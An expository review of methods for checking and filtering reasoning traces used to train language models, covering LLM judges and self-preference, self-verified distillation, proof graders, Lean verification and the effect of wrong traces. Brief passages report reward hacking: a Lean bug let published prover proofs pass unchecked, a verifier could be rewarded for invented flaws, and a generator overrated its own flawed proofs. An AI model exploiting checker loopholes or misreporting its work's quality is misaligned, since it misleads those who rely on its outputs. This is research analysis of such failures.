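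Judges also gained more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

None of this proves that a model favours its own work. A model's wrong answers are to questions it finds difficult, and it may judge any answer to those questions badly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this in experiments where a judge picks the better of two answers. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and compared the votes. In a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own inferior answers an average of 35.3% of the vote, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across the earlier experiments that Roytburg and colleagues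 repeated, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

Judges still seem to have some bias toward their own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six judges on questions about medical images, having them accept or reject one answer at a time, as they do when filtering traces. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after adjustments for the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the dataset. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that much self-preference is justified, because stronger models often do give the better answer. Harmful self-preference persists mainly on tasks the judge is bad at, and long reasoning before the verdict reduces it.

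In UQ, OpenAI's models overrated answers from their own family when given simple prompts. Running the full pipeline of checks with o3 also largely removed this bias.

### Self-Verified Distillation

Lee and Liang used the UQ checks to build training data. In their method, one model is the teacher, the judge and the student:

1. The model writes $n$ solutions to each question. Solutions that are incomplete or lack a final answer drop out.
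2. The same model checks each remaining solution for cycle consistency, factual errors and total correctness, with $v$ repeated calls per check.
3. A solution passes only if every verdict in every check is positive.
4. The first solution to pass for each question goes into the training set, and the original model trains on this set with SFT.

The prompts vary in strictness. In the factual check, the judge should lean towards accepting statements when unsure. In the correctness check, it must work out its own reference solution and accept only answers that are at least 95% correct.

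The main experiments used $n = 8$ and $v = 5$. Cycle consistency takes two calls each time, one to guess the question and one to compare, so checking each solution takes up to 20 calls. Including the 8 calls that write the solutions, the total is up to 168 calls per question, or 8.9 million for the 53,125 mathematics questions. Lee and Liang took the questions, without their answers, from the public collection OpenThoughts and trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, separately for each subject. The table shows pass@1 before and after training.

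| Model | | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Before | 9.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| | After | 12.7 | 10.0 | 26.4 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Before | 59.3 | 39.3 | 50.8 | 8.5 | 45.1 | 37.5 |
| | After | 69.3 | 46.0 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before | 62.0 | 42.3 | 61.1 | 8.7 | 38.6 | 32.4 |
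| | After | 64.7 | 48.7 | 63.1 | 12.0 | 42.8 | 38.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the 4-billion-parameter model's improvement in mathematics as 16.7 points. This is the sum of its gains on two tests, 10.0 on AIME 2026 and 6.7 on HMMT, so the average gain is 8.4 points. The abstract's figures for science (11.1) and coding (8.3) are also sums, and the average gains are 5.6 and 4.2 points.

Lee and Liang also varied the number of candidates and calls. These are the average gains of Qwen3-4B over the two tests in each subject:

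| Solutions per question | Calls per check | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 2.4 | 3.3 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 5 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Training on unchecked code solutions lowered the model's scores by 2.1 points on LiveCodeBench v5 and 1.1 on v6. In mathematics and science, even unchecked solutions helped, possibly because the "unfiltered" set already excluded incomplete solutions, so the model may have learned to finish more often. Before training, the smallest model scored 16.7% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its improvement to 26.4% may therefore come more from answering more often than from knowing more science.

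Strict checks need many candidates because they also reject some correct solutions. With $v = 5$, a solution needs 15 positive verdicts. If 30% of solutions are correct and each verdict on a correct one is positive with an independent probability of 0.9, then $0.3 \times 0.9^{15} \approx 6\%$ of solutions are both correct and accepted. One attempt per question would give a usable trace for about 6% of the questions, and eight independent attempts for about 40%. In practice, the shares depend on how consistent the verdicts are and how often the model repeatedly fails the same question. The results in mathematics and science fit this explanation, since five calls per check did worse than one call when there was a single candidate, but better when there were eight. In code, a single candidate was almost as good as eight.

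The best result in mathematics may be partly due to luck. With eight candidates, using five calls per check instead of three raised the score on AIME 2026 from 61.0% to 69.3%, but on HMMT only from 45.7% to 46.0%. On the four tests that Lee and Liang used to choose between versions of the model, the average difference was about half a point.

They also compared the three checks with a single prompt, also called five times, that asks whether the solution is correct. The single prompt gave an average gain of 4.9 points in mathematics, compared with 8.4 for the three checks. They conclude that the structure of the checks matters, but a solution had to pass 15 verdicts with the three checks and only 5 with the single prompt, so some of the difference may come from the number of verdicts. Training on every accepted solution, instead of the first one for each question, also reduced the gain to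 4.9 points. Easy questions tend to have more accepted solutions, so they may have made up too much of the larger training set.

These gains are hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 models hardly benefit from judging themselves. However, Lu and colleagues called the judge once, with one prompt, while Lee and Liang required unanimity across several prompts. Some of the improvement in mathematics and science also occurred without any checks. The best evidence that Qwen3's verdicts on its own work are informative comes from code, where the checks turned a loss into a gain. Lee and Liang evaluate the checks by the student's scores, so their results don't show how many of the accepted solutions were correct.

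### A verifier trained on 200 answers

A developer with a few reference answers can use them to train a judge. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model attempted 200 mathematics problems with known answers, so its traces could be marked right or wrong. The researchers then trained a copy of the model, the verifier, to read a problem and a trace and output "true" or "false". The verifier judged new traces for 100,000 problems without answers.

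The verifier accepted 34,731 of the traces. Kato and colleagues then kept only the tenth of these verdicts with the lowest entropy, meaning those where the verifier's probability was concentrated on very few possible next tokens. This raised precision sharply. Ranking the traces by the probability of the verdict barely helped.

| Training data | Traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25.2% |
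| 200 problems with answers | 200 | 26.6% |
| The same, plus all new traces | 100,200 | 25.6% |
| The same, plus all accepted traces | 34,931 | 27.4% |
| The same, plus the most confidently accepted traces | 3,111 | 30.1% |
| 3,000 problems with answers | 3,000 | 30.6% |

Adding all 100,000 traces gave slightly worse results than adding none. Adding fewer than 3,000 selected traces worked about as well as having 15 times as many answers. The method also worked on questions about images, for which Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote short programs. Accuracy on these questions rose from 52.2% to 54.1%, compared with 54.5% for training with 2,000 known answers.

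The mathematics test set had only 500 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two points. The improvement from 25.2% to 30.1% is probably real, but the increase from 27.4% to 30.1% could be due to chance. Kato and colleagues used another 500 problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, so the method needed 700 answers rather than 200.

Even a few reference answers let a developer measure a judge's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are right. If the judge accepts 100 solutions to problems with known answers and 90 of them are right, its precision on similar problems is probably between 84% and 96%. The developer must keep these problems out of the judge's training.

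## How are proofs checked when there is no final answer to compare?

When a problem asks for a proof, the reasoning is itself the answer. A single gap can leave the statement unproved, whereas a solution to the restaurant problem can contain a slip and still end in 108 dollars. For example, suppose the problem is to prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b. One attempt starts from (√a − √b)² ≥ 0 and multiplies out, which proves the claim. Another only checks that the inequality holds for a few pairs of numbers, which doesn't prove it for all of them. Both attempts end with the same sentence saying the claim is proved, so voting on the endings can't separate the valid proof from the invalid one.

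A developer can rewrite the problem so that it has an answer, have a model grade the proof, or have a model write the proof in a formal language that a program can check.

### Turning a proof into a question

Moshkov and colleagues had to vote on the answers after rewriting their proof problems as questions, but for inequalities the original statement can supply the answer. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, took inequalities from two textbooks and had models rewrite each one in two ways. The inequality above becomes a request for the largest constant C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds, or for the correct sign between a + b and 2√(ab). The answers are 2 and ≥. This only works if the textbook inequality is as strong as possible. If a book asked for a proof that a + b ≥ √(ab), the statement would be true but would suggest the wrong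 constant. Experts reviewed and corrected the rewritten problems, which should catch such cases.

A solver can answer the new question without a proof, because setting a = b = 1 immediately gives 2. Sheng and colleagues therefore added four language-model judges that look for conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and calculation errors. They tested 29 models on 200 new problems written by medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points when a solution had to satisfy these judges as well as reach the right answer. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% under this stricter standard. The size of the drop is approximate, because the judge of calculations agreed with human labels only 71% of the time.

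### The Open Proof Corpus

Measuring how well models grade proofs requires many proofs that people have graded by hand. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 people who had taken part in the IMO or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. In four weeks, these graders marked 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. The proofs were written by six models and covered 1,010 competition problems, and about 43% were correct.

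Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each person errs independently with probability $p$, then

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

which gives $p \approx 5\%$. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error.

OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 test proofs in a single pass, and on 90.8% with a majority vote over five passes. A judge that rejected every proof would have matched it on 64%. On these figures, GPT-5 grades about as well as a person. But both may well miss the same subtle flaws, and so make more errors than the figures indicate.

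Even this accuracy leaves many flawed proofs in a training set if the teacher is weak. If a judge with 89.3% accuracy errs equally often on correct and flawed proofs, the precision formula given earlier shows how many of the proofs it accepts are correct. The share is 82% when 36% of the candidates are correct, as in this test, and 48% when only 10% are.

The lack of a reference solution did little harm here, since giving the judges an official one changed their accuracy by less than five points in either direction and made GPT-5 no better. Who wrote the proof mattered more. Three of the four models were worst at judging their own proofs, and o3 judged 77% of its own correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of the other models'. In more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, the models admitted only 114 times that they couldn't solve the problem, and o3 made 109 of those admissions.

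The corpus also shows how often a right answer comes with a faulty proof. Dekoninck and colleagues collected solutions that reached the known final answers to 112 problems and had people check the reasoning. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on final answers, but requiring a valid proof cut o3's score by almost 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 8%. Rejection sampling with an answer key would have kept all of the faulty solutions.

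### Smaller graders on newer proofs

Checking the 292 proofs with GPT-5 cost about $118 (apparently for five passes each), so a developer with hundreds of thousands of traces would want a cheaper checker. Dekoninck and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on their human verdicts. Training raised its single-pass accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%, and with five votes it reached 88.1%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

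That result did not hold for newer proofs. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, a study by some of the same researchers, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) needed a cheap way to discard incorrect proofs so that they could compare the style of correct ones by different models. They tried Grok-4.1-Fast, GPT-OSS-120B and the 8-billion-parameter grader, but all were either too inaccurate or clearly biased in favour of certain models. In a later test on 200 solutions, the 8-billion-parameter grader was right 71.5% of the time. They suggest that it did worse than before because the problems were harder and stronger models' wrong solutions are more convincing.

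They gave up on pure proof problems and used 382 problems with known answers, but still asked for a full proof. GPT-OSS-120B first compares the final answer with the known one, then checks that each step follows from something earlier or a standard fact. The table shows how often each check agreed with GPT-5.4, a much stronger judge, on the 200 solutions.

| Check | Agreement with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
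| Final answer only | 73.0% |
| Completeness of the steps only | 88.0% |
| Both | 91.5% |

After resolving the disagreements by hand, Petrov and colleagues put the accuracy of the combined check at 93.5%. In ten of its 13 errors, it accepted a proof that skipped an important step. A small grader can therefore be useful if it has an answer to compare against, but a pure proof problem doesn't provide one.

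### Partial credit and planted errors

Competition graders don't just accept or reject a proof. They award points, usually from 0 to 7, and models find this harder. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from official solutions to the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad 2025 and planted errors that should cost a chosen number of points. This gave 48 flawed solutions, which two experts graded. The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

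$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of solutions to which one grader gave $i$ points and the other $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of grades were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. A difference of two points counts four times as much as a difference of one.

The experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the official solution and the marking scheme, and without them the best model reached 0.53. GPT-5 matched people without any help in the Open Proof Corpus, but the task there was different. A proof that is official except for one planted flaw looks sound almost everywhere, while many of the wrong proofs in the corpus were probably wrong in more obvious ways. A developer who filters traces also only needs a yes or no, so the corpus is closer to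 ordinary filtering. The planted errors are more like the mistakes a very strong teacher might make.

Ospanov and colleagues also automated the process of planting errors in proofs to create training data for graders. Claude Opus 4.6 receives a problem, its official solution, the marking scheme and a target score for each criterion. It writes a proof with suitable errors, then criticises and revises it until it has approved the proof twice in a row or reached five rounds. Experts graded 50 of these proofs, and 83% of their grades were within one point of the target. The researchers then trained two Qwen models on such proofs by supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the models' kappa on synthetic proofs.

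| Model | With official solution and scheme: before | After | Without: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |

The training helped the models apply a marking scheme. Without one, they still graded little better than chance, although they might have done better with thinking mode on. Making the data also requires an official solution, so the method can't be used directly on unsolved problems.

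### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the criticisms

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a grader and a proof writer together, and in the end replaced the human graders with repeated automatic checks:

1. The developers collect 17,503 contest problems and have a model write proofs. Experts score a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.
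2. A model called the verifier learns by reinforcement learning to list the problems in a proof and then give a score. If the experts' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward is $1 - |s' - s|$.
3. Experts score the verifier's written criticisms. A second model, the meta-verifier, learns to predict these scores, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by its verdict.
4. A proof generator trains with the verifier's score as its main reward.
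5. The improved generator writes proofs with subtler errors. An automatic procedure labels them, and the verifier trains on the new labels.

The third step fixes a flaw in step 2, which gives a verifier the full reward for correctly scoring a proof 0 even if the error it describes doesn't exist. With the meta-verifier, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier itself measured this improvement, after the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it.

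The generator also has to assess its own proof. The proof's score makes up 76% of the generator's reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment makes up the other 24%. If a proof deserves a score of 0, the generator receives 0.24 for correctly explaining why, but nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. Without this training, the generator tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

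For the automatic labels in step 5, the verifier analyses each new proof $n$ times. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks that analysis $m$ times, and it counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it. If at least $k$ valid analyses gave the lowest score found across all the analyses, the proof gets that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof gets a score of 1. The developers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

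The procedure needs both models because running the verifier repeatedly catches more flaws but also produces more false alarms. As a rough illustration, suppose the verifier notices a certain flaw in only one analysis out of five. Sixteen independent analyses would catch it at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 97\%$. But if each analysis of a *correct* proof has a 10% chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there, 16 analyses would produce at least one false alarm for 81% of the correct proofs. Self-Verified Distillation loses correct proofs this way and compensates with more candidates, while the meta-verifier is meant to remove the false alarms. Neither approach helps when the verifier never notices a flaw, so the flawed proof gets a score of 1.

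In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels fully replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgements but give no error rate. Experts' grading of the final model's competition proofs is better evidence. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times, and revised the best ones until one passed all 64 analyses or 16 rounds had gone by. It solved five of the six problems of IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, so unanimous approval coincided with correctness, at least here.

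In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled proofs by agreement among several models, had people audit the labels, and then trained graders on the labelled proofs.

### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs in full detail. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, no matter how strange its reasoning looks or which model wrote it. Majority votes and judges can't give this assurance.

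The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. A mistranslation can make a true statement false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A mathematician takes for granted that the set isn't empty. A Lean version that leaves this out is false, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. Nobody can prove the false version, so the developer can't use the problem.

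Errors that make the formal statement too easy are worse, because then a proof passes. If the conditions contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them. A formal restaurant problem in which the entrees cost both 80 and 90 dollars would allow a valid proof that the bill is 500 dollars. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports such contradictions in published test sets, along with translations that dropped part of the question. Lean's conventions cause other errors, because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. Automatic checks of about 10,000 formal problems, including several versions of the same test sets, raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the checker proved that something was wrong.

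The checking software can also have bugs. In older versions of Lean, a bug let one command report success even though the kernel had not checked a proof. At least three of the proofs published for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that a model trained by reinforcement learning will find any such loophole, because it is rewarded for every accepted proof.

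### How often the formal statement is wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation compiles if Lean accepts it as well-formed. Two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rated how well its meaning matched the original's, and it passed if both gave it at least 9 out of 10.

A GPT-5.2 agent that could search Lean's library and read its error messages produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% of the statements had translations that also passed the judges' test. Three people reviewed all 67 rejected translations and confirmed 54 of the rejections, so at least 54 of the 198 translations that compiled, or 27%, stated something different from the original. This is partly because the agent uses Lean's error messages to repair statements until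 they compile. Nearly half of the additional translations that compiled after repair failed the judges' test.

Newer models did far better with the same prompt and no tools. GPT-5.2 accepted translations of 83% of the statements for each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% for its own. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 examined the 54 rejected translations more closely and found only four real errors, less than 1% of the 454 translations attempted, though Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. The true error rate is probably higher, because GPT-5.2 also accepts some wrong translations. An expert rejected 3 of 70 in a sample of the agent's accepted translations. The statements were also mostly at undergraduate level, and 18 of the 227 were false or incomplete before translation.

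A developer without reviewers could translate each problem twice and compare the results. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried something similar on the entry criteria of 96 clinical trials, using Dafny, a language for programs with checkable specifications. One run of GPT-4.1-mini wrote the specification and another, with somewhat different instructions, wrote a program to satisfy it. The two agreed on 59.3% of the documents that could be compared. In an earlier version, both sides received the same list of extracted facts, and the check succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, but it would have missed any mistake in that list.

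### Checked proofs as training data

*OProver* (2026) uses Lean to filter its training set. It gathers formal statements from public collections, translates further problems into Lean, runs provers on them and keeps only the proofs that Lean accepts. This yields about 5 million proofs of 1.5 million statements. The model trains on them in several stages, including supervised fine-tuning. Some examples pair a failed attempt and Lean's error message with the corrected proof, so the model also learns to repair its mistakes. As the model improves, its newly accepted proofs are added to the training set.

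If a mistranslated statement has lost a condition but is still true, its proof is a correct proof of a slightly different theorem, and a student model can still learn from it. The mistranslation matters when a developer treats the formal proof as evidence that a solution written in ordinary language is right.

*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to train a grader for proofs in ordinary language. Lean labels each step of 10,634 such proofs, and the grader learns from these labels to grade proofs without Lean. On four of five tests, graders trained this way beat graders trained on PRM800K, a set of human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from Lean, since the new training set also contains more proof-like text. Measuring Lean's contribution would require training another grader on the same proofs with labels from a language model.

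## Do wrong traces harm the model trained on them?

Votes, test runs and judges all let some wrong traces through, and some developers don't check the answers at all. Several groups have trained students on only wrong traces and found little damage, although others did find damage. One would expect the student to learn the mistakes, because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a trace, right or wrong. The results seem to depend on the kind of mistake, the problems that a filter removes, and how much the student already knew.

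### Training on nothing but wrong traces

In the most direct test, Yu and colleagues trained one copy of each student on their 22,222 traces with right answers and another on the 25,778 with wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests. The last column, calculated from these averages, is the improvement from wrong traces as a share of the improvement from right ones.

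| Student | Before training | Right traces | Wrong traces | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |

Across these runs and a second set with a different loss function, students trained on wrong traces kept 94.7% of the gain. On tests of science, general knowledge and programming, the two kinds of student usually scored within about a point of each other.

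The gap between training on right and wrong traces stayed small with other teachers. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 38.5% when trained on right traces from Google's Gemma 3 12B and 38.4% when trained on wrong ones. With the much longer traces that Qwen3-4B writes in thinking mode, the scores were 46.5% and 44.4%.

Wrong traces can help when right ones are scarce. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 right traces, it scored 20.4%. It scored 26.4% when they added five wrong traces for every right one. The benefit shrank as the number of right traces grew.

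*Shape of Thought* reported similar results a year earlier. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote right and wrong solutions, to the same training problems where possible. The researchers trained student models on the right solutions, the wrong ones or solutions written by people. On GSM8K, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 29% with human solutions, 38% with right model-written traces and 40% with wrong ones. On MATH-500, the scores were 17%, 23% and 19%, in the same order. Each score is the best test result from any point in training, so all are somewhat inflated.

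Wrong traces were much less useful for training on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. Three student models scored 34% to 38% after training on right traces but only 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones. Before training, none of them solved any of the puzzles without worked examples in the prompt, so they still learned something from the wrong traces, though only about half as much. Countdown requires an exact sequence of operations, and a wrong trace ends with an expression that misses the target.

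### Wrong traces and other subjects

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning from Mistakes* that models trained on wrong mathematics traces do better in other subjects than models trained on right ones. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to problems from Moshkov and colleagues' dataset, and the researchers trained five students separately on equal numbers of right and wrong traces. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5% on four mathematics tests with either kind. On three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, it averaged 51.4% after training on right traces and 66.2% after training on wrong ones. Wrong traces led by 10 to 15 points on these general tests for all five students. The mathematics results were mixed, with right traces 4.5 points ahead for the 14-billion-parameter student and wrong ones 2.1 points ahead for the 32-billion-parameter student.

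Tian and colleagues attribute this to wrong solutions being more varied than right ones, which tend to follow a few templates that a student model can overfit. They therefore propose training on all the solutions and giving more weight to examples whose loss has fallen least since the previous pass through the data.

However, many of their wrong traces may not contain a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the 3,660 wrong mathematics traces by type of error and put 2,599 (71%) in a category called "Evaluation System". The name suggests a problem with how the answer was marked rather than with the mathematics. In addition, many of the answers in Moshkov and colleagues' dataset came from votes, so a trace that contradicts one may be right.

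The scores on general reasoning may also partly measure whether a student answers in the expected format. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, where guessing would have given about 10%. If training on correct mathematics traces made students worse at following the answer format, their scores would fall even if they reasoned as well as before.

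Tian and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, training the students on MMLU questions. As one would expect, correct traces beat wrong ones on general reasoning by 2 to 5 points for all four Qwen students, but not for Llama.

### Does filtering improve the student?

A developer with a mixture of right and wrong traces needs to know whether filtering them is worthwhile. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* while building OpenThoughts3, a dataset of 1.2 million traces. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, each changing one step of the pipeline. In each experiment, they normally trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

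The comparison of filters started with 63,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1. For each filter, 31,600 examples were drawn from the answers that passed it. The table shows the average score over all eight tests for training data from each subject, with standard errors of 0.4 or 0.5 points.

| Selection | Mathematics data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Most common answer | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
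| GPT-4o-mini approves the answer | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| None, all 63,200 examples | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |

Voting helped a little with code, but random selection was slightly better than either check in mathematics and science. No filter clearly beat keeping everything, so Guha and colleagues left the answers in OpenThoughts3 unfiltered.

This experiment provides limited evidence about the effect of wrong traces, because its filters were weak. GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model, judged the work of a much stronger one with a single short question. It also carried out the votes. For mathematics, it read the ends of 16 solutions and listed those with the most common answer. For code, it decided which programs were equivalent by reading them instead of running them. Neither filter used a reference answer. As described earlier, a judge like this removes many right solutions to hard problems,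 so the filtered sets may have been hardly more accurate than the random ones.

An earlier version of the same project did use references. DeepSeek-R1 answered 173,000 questions, mostly in mathematics. The developers ran its programs on existing tests, and a judge compared its mathematics answers with known ones. About 114,000 traces passed and became OpenThoughts-114k. Hugging Face's *OpenThinker-32B-Unverified*, a model card, compares students trained on the verified traces with students trained on all of them:

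| Student and data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, part I | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, verified | 31.3 | 30.7 | 84.4 | 38.9 | 41.8 |
| 7B, all | 34.0 | 29.3 | 83.0 | 39.4 | 43.8 |
| 32B, verified | 66.7 | 53.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 | 68.9 |
| 32B, all | 60.7 | 44.0 | 90.0 | 60.6 | 69.2 |

*Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, an announcement by Bespoke Labs, one of the organisations behind the project, concludes that keeping traces that fail verification "can harm performance". The evidence is the larger student's AIME scores, which are averages over five runs. The two AIME tests have 45 problems in total, so the student trained on verified traces succeeded in 140 of 225 attempts and the one also trained on failed traces in 124. Even if all attempts were independent, this difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors. The developers also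 trained the two students on different computing clusters. Still, the student trained on verified traces did about as well or better with a third fewer examples, so the failed traces were of little use.

Filtering has a clearer benefit when a model learns to program from its own solutions. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a two-stage method for this. In one experiment, only programs that passed the tests were kept for the second stage: 276 of 410 on one benchmark, 586 of 945 on another and 689 of 2,500 on a third. Single-attempt accuracy improved on all three, even though the filter also removed some tasks from the training set. Lee and Liang's model got worse at programming when it trained on its own unchecked code. A stronger teacher's failed program may still contain methods that are new to the student, which is less likely when the student wrote the program itself.

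### What else a filter removes

Most traces with wrong answers belong to hard problems. Suppose a teacher attempts each problem 16 times. A filter that keeps only correct answers might leave 14 traces for an easy problem, 2 for a hard one and none for a problem the teacher never solves. A student trained on the filtered traces therefore gets easier problems than one trained on the rejected traces, so any difference between the two students may come from the difficulty of the problems as well as the correctness of the traces.

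This effect probably explains a striking result by Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*. They ran DeepSeek-R1's solutions to competition problems on up to 50 tests each and trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three selections:

| Traces | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

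On LiveCodeBench, the student trained on failed programs scored 5.3 points higher than the one trained on correct programs. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed programs were attempts at harder problems, and they chose to prioritise a variety of problems over correctness in their dataset. The first row has almost three times as many examples as the others, so it doesn't show that adding wrong traces is better than adding right ones.

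*OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) reports a weaker result. Selecting 500,000 examples with model-written tests was only marginally better than choosing them at random. The paper gives a similar reason, which is that the tests removed whole questions, including some with correct solutions. Wu and colleagues instead chose the best of several programs written for each invented problem, and their student scored 6.4 points higher than with unchecked programs. So a filter seems more useful if it replaces a wrong trace with a right one for the same problem than if it drops the problem.

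### The same problems, right and wrong

One way to separate correctness from difficulty is to use only problems for which the same model produced both a right and a wrong trace. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* does this for supervised fine-tuning and for on-policy self-distillation. In self-distillation, only a copy of the student acting as teacher sees the trace, and the student doesn't imitate the trace. The traces came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the students were two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, one for text and one for problems with images. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points.

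| Method | Teacher's traces | Text problems | Image problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Right | −5.65 | +2.06 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Wrong | +0.56 | +0.93 |
| On-policy self-distillation | Right | +1.95 | +3.69 |
| On-policy self-distillation | Wrong | +1.95 | +2.98 |

The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning copies the errors in a wrong trace, including its final steps, while self-distillation hardly does. For text, however, fine-tuning on right traces did far more damage than on wrong ones, and the paper acknowledges that correctness can't explain this. For images, the difference between right and wrong traces comes entirely from one of the five tests. Without that test, the average gains are 1.5 points from right traces and 1.6 from wrong ones.

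The stronger evidence comes from the 3,044 image problems that the teacher solved and the student initially didn't, where the student has the most to learn from its teacher. Fine-tuning on right traces raised the student's accuracy on these problems by 5.3 points, while fine-tuning on wrong traces raised it by 2.1, so correctness did matter when the student imitated the traces. With self-distillation, the gains were 11.8 points for right traces and 11.1 for wrong ones.

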